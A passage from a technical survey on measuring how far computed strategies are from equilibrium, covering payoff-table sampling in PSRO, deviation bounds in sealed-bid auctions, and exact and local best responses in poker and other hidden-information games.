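| d₂ | 0.20 (0.20) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| d₃ | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.90 (0.10) |

In the estimated table's equilibrium, each player mixes evenly between their first two policies. The prediction for d₃ against a₃ is wrong by 0.80, so the standard bound is 1.60, which is useless because no gain can exceed 1. But the attacker never plays a₃ and the defender never plays d₃, so this error has zero weight for both players. The largest weighted error is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, for d₃, so the weighted bound is 0.06. The signed bound is 0.01, because the error for d₃ is an overestimate and therefore harmless. Each player's true gain is also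 0.01.

The same kind of error would matter in a column the attacker uses. If d₃'s true payoff against a₂ were 1 instead of 0.24, d₃ would average 0.65 against the attacker's mix, and the defender could gain 0.16 by switching to it.

### The payoffs that have to be measured

To remove prediction errors from the bound altogether, the analyst has to simulate every defender policy against each attacker policy in the equilibrium, and every attacker policy against each defender policy in it. With n_D and n_A policies in the pools, of which the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A, this takes

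n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

pairs. For two pools of 21 policies, it is 80 of the 441 pairs if each player mixes between two policies, but 360 if each uses twelve.

An analyst working from a log of past play also needs these same one-player deviations. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) describes an earlier method that confirms a candidate equilibrium by checking its deviations and leaves other cells of the table empty. Lanier and colleagues fill those cells with predictions. The predictions influence which equilibrium the solver finds, but they can't affect either player's gain from deviating from it once the required pairs have been simulated.

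The analyst doesn't know beforehand which policies the equilibrium will use, so they solve the table, simulate any required pairs that are missing, and repeat until none are missing. Each round that finds missing pairs completes at least one new row or column, so this takes at most n_D + n_A rounds. In the worst case, the analyst has to measure the whole table.

### A certificate without the true payoffs

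The weighted and signed bounds both contain the difference between estimated and true payoffs, so an analyst can't compute them when the true payoffs are unknown. Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate that needs only simulated payoffs. For each player, the analyst sets every unsimulated payoff to the maximum, 1, then compares the payoff of the best deviation with the player's estimated current payoff. Apart from noise in the simulated payoffs, this can't understate a deviation's payoff. The certificate is the larger of the two players' results plus a margin for that noise. It requires the analyst to have simulated every pair in which both policies belong to the equilibrium.

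Suppose the analyst in the example has not simulated d₃ against a₂ or a₃. Setting both payoffs to 1 gives d₃ an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The defender's estimated current payoff is 0.50, so the certificate is 0.15 plus the margin. Simulating d₃ against a₂ would lower the certificate, but simulating it against a₃ would not.

The margin is wide because it has to remain valid when earlier results determine what to simulate next, as in the adaptive intervals for the stock market. The following table shows how much simulation a 95% certificate requires when 80 of 441 pairs need measuring and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

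| Margin | Runs per pair | Runs in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | 4 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Simulating all 441 pairs four times each takes 1,764 runs, and the 0.05 certificate takes about 18 times as many. But the full table from those 1,764 runs would also have a margin of 0.48. Reducing the full table's margin to 0.05 would take about 180,000 runs.

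Lanier and colleagues tested the certificate in 48 trials with four runs per pair. It was always valid, but it averaged about 0.94 in two of the games and 0.52 in the third, while the actual largest gains averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. The noise margin made the certificate less precise, and so did measuring the pairs required by the true equilibrium, because the estimated equilibrium sometimes used other policies.

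The optimistic fill works badly for finding the equilibrium. It makes every unsimulated policy pair look excellent, so the solver moves to one, simulation shows that it is ordinary, and the solver moves to the next. This approach produced a certificate only after 90% to 97% of the table had been simulated. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the same fill for entries that a learner has observed too rarely.

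### How the method chooses what to simulate

Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), Lanier and colleagues' method, replaces the first step of PSRO. It keeps every payoff it has measured in earlier rounds and spends a limited budget on new ones:

1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers, such as a summary of what it does in 32 test situations.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict a pair's payoffs from the two descriptions, each on a different random resample of the measured payoffs. Their average fills the unmeasured cells, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is.
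3. Solve 32 plausible versions of the table, each with a random 80% of the policies and with unmeasured payoffs drawn from the range of predictions. Average each player's equilibrium probabilities over these versions.
4. Score each unmeasured pair by multiplying the defender's probability, the attacker's probability and the uncertainty, then simulate the pair with the highest score.

Averaging the players' probabilities separately matters when the 32 solutions disagree. If one solution pairs d₁ with a₁ and another pairs d₂ with a₂, the method also gives a positive score to d₁ against a₂ and to d₂ against a₁. It also adds some probability to every policy, in case all 32 solutions are wrong about which policies matter.

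In 15% of its choices, the method ignores the score and simulates a random pair. Two policies can behave identically in the test situations and very differently elsewhere, so a fixed rule that relies on the descriptions could keep missing an important policy. Lanier and colleagues prove that such a rule fails in some games, though in their tests the share of random choices made little difference. The score also favours pairs that both players use, but the guarantee requires pairs that only one of them uses. Lanier and colleagues leave a rule that targets those pairs to future work.

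### Results at the same budget

The main comparison used two artificial games with 21 policies per player, small enough to compute every true payoff. In the first, each payoff is the product of one number for the defender's policy and one for the attacker's. The second is a Blotto game with five soldiers and three fields. PSRO started with three policies per player and ran for twelve iterations, until each pool had 14. In each iteration, the methods could simulate about 5% of the current payoff table, with four runs per pair. The table gives the largest deviation gain in the full 21-policy game after the last iteration, averaged over 16 repetitions.

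| Method | Product game | Blotto | Total runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random pairs, one value for all other cells | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Because RWPS keeps old measurements, measuring 5% per iteration adds up to about a third of the final table. In the product game, RWPS's result was not significantly different from that of simulating every pair. Simulating every pair was clearly better in Blotto, where the equilibrium uses about twelve policies per player, so few payoffs are irrelevant.

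The rivals differ in how well they suit such a small budget. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) proposed two of them. Minimum-regret-first search checks deviations from whichever joint action looks closest to equilibrium so far. Information-gain search is meant for noisy payoffs and needs repeated samples of each pair. Progressive sampling, used by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues, is intended to guarantee the accuracy of the whole table. One version begins with 294 samples per pair, but the budget in the last iteration covered only ten pairs, so it could not eliminate anything. It matched RWPS in separate tests with 100 times as many samples as it takes to measure the full table once, so its poor result here is not evidence against it at the budgets it was designed for.

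To see where the improvement came from, Lanier and colleagues tested their predictor with randomly chosen pairs. In the product game, this lowered the largest gain from 0.113 to 0.058, and adding the score lowered it to 0.024. The learned predictor accounts for 62% of the improvement and the score for 38%, and the split in Blotto was the same. Much of the predictor's success comes from learning which policies generally do well or badly. In a smaller test where the descriptions carried no information about payoffs, RWPS still reached 0.060, compared with 0.045 with useful descriptions and 0.092 with random sampling. Minimum-regret-first search, which doesn't use descriptions, reached 0.053. The product game suits such a predictor particularly well because its payoffs depend on one number per policy.

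RWPS also benefits from the growing pools because it can learn from every earlier iteration. Lanier and colleagues state, without giving figures, that minimum-regret-first search is stronger at low budgets when the pool is fixed and there is no history to learn from. An analyst with a fixed list of policies and few simulator runs is therefore probably better off using that older method.

They tested the bounds on fixed pools, in 240 runs on three artificial games. Including the solver's error, the signed bound averaged a quarter of the standard bound, and was about four to six times tighter depending on the game. The weighted bound was about half the standard one. The signed bound needs the true payoffs, and the certificate that doesn't need them was far looser in the tests. No single bound is therefore both four to six times tighter and usable without the true payoffs, although the paper's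 conclusion describes its bounds as both.

On two cyber-defence simulators, RWPS started with a measured table of five or six policies per player. Each player then gained one policy, which created 11 or 13 new pairs. RWPS reached the lowest deviation gain of any method after simulating one new pair, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of them. A variant that kept the predictor but chose pairs at random worked almost as well on one simulator and took four pairs instead of one on the other. On a third simulator, all methods that were allowed to simulate any pairs did about equally well, because noise hid the differences between policies.

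### A small gap inside the pool

The cyber-defence tests counted only deviations to policies already in the pools, which held at most seven per player. An attacker policy that nobody has trained can still easily exploit a defence that has no gap in this restricted game. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) illustrates the problem with a zero-sum game. The entries are payoffs to the row player.

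| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose both pools contain only A and C. C beats A, so both players choose C and the gap in the restricted game is 0. In the full game, either player could gain 2 by switching to B, so the gap is 4. Measuring A and C more accurately would not reveal this, and neither would the certificate, because it fills in missing payoffs only for policies in the pool.

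Another mix of the pool's policies has a smaller full gap than the pool's equilibrium. If both players chose A about 41% of the time and C otherwise, the full gap would be 2.45, the lowest that any mix of A and C can achieve. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the smallest full-game exploitability that a pool can achieve its population exploitability, and choose new policies to reduce it. Their definition averages over players, so the population exploitability here is 1.22. Adding a policy can never increase population exploitability, since the players can ignore the new policy. But the full gap of the pool's equilibrium can rise from one iteration to the next, as *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) points out.

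In this example, PSRO would train B next and reach the full game's equilibrium. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that picks the mix using only payoffs within the pool, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This holds even with exact payoffs and exact best responses, so better payoff estimation cannot fix it.

When researchers can't compute exact best responses, they often combine the policies from several PSRO runs and measure deviations within this larger pool. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) similarly adds a fixed set of test policies and calls the result "proxy regret". These measures can only understate the full gap. Wang and colleagues checked the combined pool in games where they could compute exact best responses, and found that strategies with a large full gap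 could have a small one within the pool. The error also differed between methods, enough to reverse a ranking. Fictitious play, which responds to an even mix of all earlier policies, had a larger full gap than the method it was compared with, but a smaller gap within the combined pool.

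## Sealed-bid auctions: estimating the gap from sampled values and bids

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can bid any amount, so an analyst can't list every possible deviation. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) tests a finite list of bids and bounds how much better any other bid could be.

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the other bids. The highest bidder gets the item and pays the amount they bid. Bidders know what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to their rivals, so theorists treat the values as random draws from a distribution. A strategy is a function that maps each possible value to a bid, and a deviation is a switch to another strategy. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no bidder can gain by deviating.

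Theorists know exact equilibria mainly for simple cases, such as one item and independent values. Finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) cites a proof that, when values are correlated, it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists. Researchers therefore compute candidate strategies, often by machine learning, and then have to check them.

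### Gains that depend on the bidder's value

Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half their value, a bid of b (up to 0.5) wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value, since each is making a best response to the other.

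If both bidders bid their full value, neither makes a profit, because the winner pays exactly what the item is worth to them. Against a rival who bids their full value, a bid of b wins with probability b, so the best bid is again v/2, which earns v²/4 on average.

| Bidder's value | Best bid against a truthful rival | Gain over truthful bidding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
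| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ex interim gain is the gain at a particular value, and the ex ante gain is its average over all values, here 1/12, or about 0.083. The two bidders' ex ante gains add up to a Nash gap of about 0.167. Pieroth and Sandholm bound each bidder's gain separately.

Testing only fixed bids, which are the same for every value, can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose a bidder bids 30% of their value against a rival who bids half of theirs. This earns 0.14 on average. The best fixed bid, 0.25, earns only 0.125, so no fixed bid improves on the bidder's current strategy. But bidding half their value would earn 0.167, so the true deviation gain is 0.027.

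A small ex ante gain can also hide a large mistake at rare values. A bidder who bids half their value, but bids 0 when it is above 0.99, gives up almost 0.5 at those high values but only 0.005 on average. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) warns of this in auctions where bidders decide repeatedly whether to stay in. All 150 learned joint strategies passed its test for a small ex ante gain, but nine did not match the reference strategies. If the ex ante gain is zero, any remaining mistakes are at values that together have probability zero, as *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) notes.

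### Sampling rivals' bids

With independent values, Pieroth and Sandholm estimate a bidder's largest ex interim gain as follows:

1. Draw N samples, each with one value for every bidder, and use the strategies to turn the values into bids. Observed bids work too.
2. Choose a grid of possible values for the bidder and a grid of alternative bids.
3. For each value and alternative bid, average the payoff against the N sampled sets of rival bids.
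4. Subtract the average payoff of the bid that the bidder's strategy prescribes at that value.
5. Take the largest difference.

The analyst can reuse the same rival bids for every value on the grid, because the bidder's own value gives no information about the rivals. They need samples from the value distribution but no formula for it.

Suppose five bids sampled from a truthful rival are 0.12, 0.35, 0.41, 0.68 and 0.90. A bidder with value 0.8 who also bids truthfully earns 0.

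| Alternative bid | Auctions won | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 of 5 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.04 |

The estimated gain at this value is 0.18, and the true gain is 0.16. A bid just above 0.41 would have won the same three auctions as 0.50 and averaged 0.234, so the grid missed 0.054 of the largest gain in the sample. The 0.234 figure is further from the true gain because the maximum of sample estimates tends to be biased upward.

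### Jumps between grid points

A slightly higher bid can win the item, so a bidder's payoff can jump between neighbouring bids. If a rival always bids 0.5, a bidder with value 1 earns nothing by bidding 0.5 and 0.499 by bidding 0.501. Testing one bid therefore may not tell the analyst much about the next, and a fine grid of bids, which would be enough if payoffs changed smoothly, may not be enough here.

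The solution is to show that the jumps are spread out. Each sample gives a payoff function with a jump at the highest rival bid. The N functions are (w, k)-dispersed if no interval reaching a distance w either side of a point contains jumps from more than k of them. In a first-price auction with payoffs between −1 and 1, moving a bid by at most w then changes its average payoff by at most

D(w) = (1 − k/N) × w + 2k/N.

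The first term covers samples without a jump, where a higher bid only costs more, and the second uses the worst case for samples with a jump.

Rival bids are spread out if the values are spread out and the strategies don't bunch the bids together. Pieroth and Sandholm assume that the probability density of the values is bounded, and that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as values change. Bidding half of one's value halves the range of bids, which doubles their density but keeps it bounded. Bidding the square of one's value bunches low bids so tightly that their density is unbounded. The assumption also excludes strategies that give the same bid for a range of values, as can happen with a reserve price or a budget limit.

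Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every bidder's largest ex interim gain is at most the grid estimate plus

4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ)) + 3D(w) + D(Lw).

Here n is the number of bidders, L is the steepest slope of the bidder's strategy, and d measures how complicated the payoff functions are. For the one-item first-price auction, d is 2. The first two terms account for sampling error, and the last two account for the gaps between grid points for values and bids.

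For the two-bidder example, Pieroth and Sandholm's constants give the following 95% margins if the grid is very fine. The last column leaves out the dispersion terms.

| Samples | Full margin | Sampling error only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| 100 million | 0.021 | 0.004 |

With a million samples, the method still cannot guarantee that a bidder who bids half their value would gain less than 0.18 by deviating, although the true gain is 0. The actual errors are much smaller than the guaranteed margins. For a truthful bidder with value 1, the typical error with a million samples is below 0.001.

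Dispersion accounts for four fifths of the margin, but it isn't necessary for bounding the error in this auction. Raising a bid to the next grid point never loses an auction that the lower bid would have won, and it costs at most w more. The grid of bids therefore misses a gain of at most w, even if all the rivals' bids are identical. A similar argument applies to the grid of values if higher values lead to higher bids and nobody bids above their value. The margin can then be reduced to the last column plus a small multiple of w. Dispersion is more useful with several items, where rounding bids up can change which bundle a bidder wins.

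### When values depend on each other

In many auctions, a bidder's information is correlated with its rivals' information. A company that receives a promising geological report on an oil field should expect its rivals to have promising reports too. The bids it should expect from them therefore depend on its own report, so the analyst can't use the same sample of rival bids for every report. The analyst also can't wait for repeated samples of the same report, because an exact repeat has probability zero when observations are continuous.

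Pieroth and Sandholm divide each bidder's possible observations into segments and pool the samples within each one. For each segment, they find the single grid bid with the highest average payoff. To estimate the ex ante gain, they average these payoffs over the segments, weighted by the number of samples, and subtract the average payoff of the current strategy. They give no ex interim guarantee for this case.

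Using one bid per segment loses little if the distribution describing the rivals' situation hardly changes within the segment. Pieroth and Sandholm measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If τ is the largest such distance between the distributions for any two observations in a segment, the best single bid earns at most 2τ less than the best bidding function on that segment.

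With probability at least 1 − 4δ, they bound the ex ante gain by the estimate plus

2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ)) + the weighted average over segments of min(1, τ + S + D).

S and D are the sampling and dispersion errors calculated from that segment's samples alone. The strategies must meet the same conditions as before, and the rivals' observations must have bounded densities within each segment. Because of the cap at 1, a segment with a large τ has little effect if few observations fall into it. The formula has τ where the step it relies on has 2τ, so it is safer to use 2τ.

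The bound is also useless when bidders know their own values exactly. The definition of τ compares the joint distributions of the bidder's own value and the rivals' observations, so two different known values count as completely different distributions, and τ is 1 in every segment. The analyst can fix this by applying τ to the rivals' observations alone and adding the width of the segment, because a small change in the bidder's own value changes the payoff by no more than that amount.

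For example, suppose that when one bidder's value is x, the rival's value y has density 1 + (2x − 1)(2y − 1), so high values tend to occur together. With ten equal segments, τ for the rival's value is 0.05, and grouping adds at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2 to the error. Twenty segments would halve this bound but leave half as many samples in each segment. With the best number of segments for each N, the total error shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times as many samples instead of four.

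Narrower segments don't always reduce τ. If the rival has exactly the same value as the bidder half the time, τ is at least 0.5 for any two different values, however close. A distance that treats nearby values as similar would avoid this, but Pieroth and Sandholm judged one such distance too weak for payoffs with jumps.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) introduced the grid-and-dispersion method in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* and used it to measure the gain from deviating when everyone bids truthfully. They also claimed an ex ante guarantee for correlated values, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it did not account for deviations in which the bid depends on the bidder's value.

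### Checks in practice and later work

Pieroth and Sandholm report no experiments. As a next step, they suggest combining their method with algorithms that compute equilibria. Researchers who train bidding strategies already use similar estimates. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) tests an evenly spaced grid of bids against a batch of samples and takes the largest gain over all values and bidders.

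*Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) uses a different method to cover the values between those tested. When bidders' values are independent, the expected payoff from a fixed bid is a straight-line function of the bidder's value. The best-response payoff is the maximum of these lines, so between two tested values it can't rise above the straight line joining the best-response payoffs at those values. This gives an upper bound on the gain at every value, but Pieroth and Sandholm object that it doesn't allow for errors in sampling or in the search for the best bid.

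The gap remains difficult to estimate in auctions with many items. With ten items there are 1,024 possible bundles, and a bidder may bid on each. Pieroth and Sandholm give bounds for general combinatorial auctions that grow exponentially with this complexity, but they hope that special structure, such as items that are substitutes for one another, will allow better bounds.

The gap is also harder to estimate in auctions with several rounds, because bidders learn from earlier rounds. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* handles this by including the bidders' public beliefs in the state of the game and computes an upper bound on the gain. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) proves that its checker's error shrinks with finer grids and more samples. Pieroth and Sandholm note that this proof assumes continuous payoffs,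 so it applies to auctions only after the jumps in their payoffs are smoothed out.

For one-item auctions with independent values, Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, prove that about n/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate every bidder's expected payoff to within ε, simultaneously for all strategies in which bids never fall as values rise. No method can succeed with substantially fewer samples. The strategies can have flat stretches, so the result allows for reserve prices. An equilibrium of the auction with sampled values is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the true auction, much as with an estimated payoff table.

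Fu and Lin also show that the guarantee can't cover all strategies. Suppose one bidder has value 1 and bids 0.5, and the rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1. For any finite sample of the rival's values, the rival has two possible strategies that give the same bids at every sampled value but very different bids everywhere else. We can't tell them apart from the sample, even though the first bidder might nearly always win against one and nearly always lose to the other.

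## Poker, phantom tic-tac-toe and Go: exact and learned best responses

Unlike a bidder in a sealed-bid auction, who acts once, a poker player acts several times in each hand. A poker strategy has to specify what to do with every possible hand after every sequence of bets, so the number of possible deviations is enormous even in toy games. Leduc poker, the six-card benchmark, has only 288 situations in which a player must act, but *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of pure strategies at over 10⁸⁶. A program can find the best one without listing them all, because it can work backwards from the end of the game and choose the best action in each situation separately.

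### Walking through the game tree

A game tree has a point for every state of the game and a branch for every action or card that can come next. In a game with hidden information, several states can look the same to a player, for example because they differ only in the opponent's cards. Game theorists call such a group an information set, and the player's strategy has to treat every state in it alike.

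Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the standard way to compute a best response to a fixed opponent:

1. Go down the tree and record each state's reach probability, which is the probability that chance and the opponent's strategy lead there if the responder plays towards it.
2. At the end of the game, take each group of final states that look the same to the responder. Multiply each state's payoff by its reach probability and add up the results.
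3. Go back up the tree. Wherever the responder acts, keep the action with the highest total. Wherever chance or the opponent acts, add up the totals of the branches.

The total at the top of the tree is the best response's expected payoff.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose the first player bets one more chip whatever the card. The second player can then fold or call.

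| Second player's card | Payoff from folding | Average payoff from calling | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | −1 | −2 | Fold |
| Queen | −1 | 0 | Call |
| King | −1 | 2 | Call |

The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns (−1 + 0 + 2)/3, or 1/3 of a chip per game. When the second player holds the queen, calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, and the player can't see which card the opponent has. A program that chose separately in each state would call against the jack and fold against the king, and would report an average of 1/2 per game instead of 1/3. This is the same mistake as taking the maximum separately for each sampled coin in matching pennies.

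The walk visits each state only once, but that can still be too many. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, in which each player has two private cards and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. It has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson and colleagues calculated that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all. They got the time down to about a day with four shortcuts, none of which is an approximation:

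- The program walks through a smaller tree that contains only public events, meaning bets and shared cards. At each point it handles all of a player's possible hands together (up to 1,326), so it looks up the opponent's probabilities once instead of once per hand. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
- When the players show their cards, only the ranking of the hands matters. The program sorts the hands by strength and keeps running totals of the opponent's reach probabilities for weaker and stronger hands, correcting for hands that share a card. This is 7.7 times as fast as comparing every pair of hands.
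- Suits are often interchangeable, so the program examines one version of each situation and counts it several times. This makes the tree 21.5 times smaller, provided the strategy also treats the suits alike.
- The tree splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can handle. Together they take 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

This program let researchers measure for the first time how exploitable serious limit hold'em programs were. Most of these programs came from solving a simplified game that grouped similar hands together. Johanson and colleagues found that when the solver ran long enough, the strategy kept improving in the simplified game while its exploitability in the real game slowly rose. Researchers could not have detected this rise by measuring the gap in the simplified game, just as measuring the gap within a pool of cyber-defence policies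 does not show how much a policy that was never trained could gain.

### Cepheus

The same calculation later verified Cepheus, the program that "essentially" solved limit hold'em, as Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015. Cepheus computed its strategy by repeated self-play, making 1,579 passes through the whole game in 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores. A best response to the final strategy wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. This figure averages over the two seats, so the Nash gap is twice as large, about 0.002 big blinds per game.

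The results for the two seats also bound the game's value. Bowling and colleagues show that the dealer's expected winnings at an equilibrium are between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game. The width of this interval, 0.002, is the Nash gap.

"Essentially" solved means that nobody could tell the strategy from an exact equilibrium by playing against it for a lifetime. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Winnings in a single game have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard error of about 0.0006 big blinds. The opponent would have to win at least 1.64 times this on average, or about 0.001 big blinds per game, to show at the 95% level that Cepheus was losing. Cepheus's exploitability is just below that threshold. Checking the result by sampling games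 would therefore have been impractical, even for someone who already knew the best response. The tree walk avoids this problem by computing the average over all cards and actions directly.

### Exact evaluation in games with billions of states

Most researchers who train neural networks to play games with hidden information can't devote a computing cluster to each evaluation, so they have usually measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker or played their programs against each other in larger ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, object to both practices. A program succeeds in a tiny game by learning precise probabilities for a handful of recurring situations, but in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

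They therefore wrote fast evaluation programs for five games of intermediate size. In phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, the players can't see each other's moves. In hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, which here has nine cells. Both games have an ordinary version, in which a player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again, and an "abrupt" version, in which that player loses the turn. In liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make rising bids about all four dice until one accuses the other of lying.

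| Game | States | Information sets | Value to the first player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar's dice | 0.24 billion | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

An exact evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The programs generate payoffs as needed instead of storing them. In the board games, they also split the work among processors after the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the Nash gap.

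They used these programs to test a widespread belief about policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO is the best known of these methods. Many researchers thought they would fail if a program trained against itself in a game with hidden information, because each side's best response keeps changing and learning can cycle instead of settling. These researchers had therefore developed specialised methods. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods would do just as well if they were tuned carefully and given enough encouragement to keep mixing between actions.

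They compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones: neural fictitious self-play; policy-space response oracles; ESCHER, which builds on the regret-minimisation approach behind Cepheus; and R-NaD, which repeatedly pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds to guard against the optimizer's curse. The two stages took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

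None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. ESCHER did badly in every game. Policy-space response oracles found an equilibrium of dark hex on some seeds but not on others with the same settings, and did poorly in three of the other games. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD performed almost as well as the policy-gradient methods in a few cases.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that this does not settle the question. Four of the five games are fairly similar, the tests included only one version of each specialised approach, and longer training might have changed the order. The comparison may also have slightly favoured the policy-gradient methods, because their starting value for the strength of mixing came from earlier work that had found it effective in such games, whereas the specialised methods mostly started from the defaults in published code. Still, anyone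 who thinks a better-tuned specialised method would win can now check in a minute or two, without first agreeing on opponents.

Fan and Farina (2026) used the benchmarks this way in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, which tested a modified PPO on liar's dice and the two abrupt games. With five seeds per game, the modified PPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every tuned policy-gradient baseline, and it used about 5% more computation.

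Their change removes a source of noise that does not go away as the players approach equilibrium. Suppose the first player in matching pennies shows heads and the second player tosses a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good for the first player, but the usual estimate of the gain from heads is 1 or −1, depending on the second player's coin. Fan and Farina train a network to predict the payoff of each action and average over the second player's possible actions. If the predictions are accurate, the estimate is always 0, the correct value.

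Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, also use the gap, which they call NashConv, to compare training methods on five benchmark games. Their program learns a model of the game from a limited amount of real play, then trains inside that model. They report that, early in training, it makes better use of real play than methods without a model do.

### Local best response in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to search the whole game tree. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead test a program by playing hands against it with a simple opponent that knows the program's strategy. They call this opponent a local best response because it looks only one action ahead.

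The local best response doesn't see the program's cards, but it keeps a probability for each pair of cards the program might hold. After every action by the program, it multiplies each probability by how often the program would take that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. On its own turn, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its action, although the program may fold in response. The value of a bet of size a, when the local best response has nothing to call, is then

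f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the probability of winning if it doesn't. The local best response compares this with the value of checking and of other bet sizes, and picks the highest.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 and the local best response has a weak hand that would win 30% of the time. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. A bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, but the local best response would win only 15% of the time against the remaining hands, because the program folds its weakest ones. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 10) = 3.8, which is more than checking, so the local best response bluffs.

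Lisý and Bowling first tried the method on a program that always calls, whose best response they could work out exactly. With 200 big blinds per player, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand.

| What the local best response may do | Average winnings per hand, in big blinds |
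| --- | --- |
| Fold or call | 0 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 34 |
| The same, but only call in the first two rounds | 49 |

The local best response became stronger after removing some of its options. With all its options, it bet everything as soon as it was slightly ahead and sometimes fell behind when later cards appeared. All three results are valid lower bounds, so an analyst can try several versions and use the highest.

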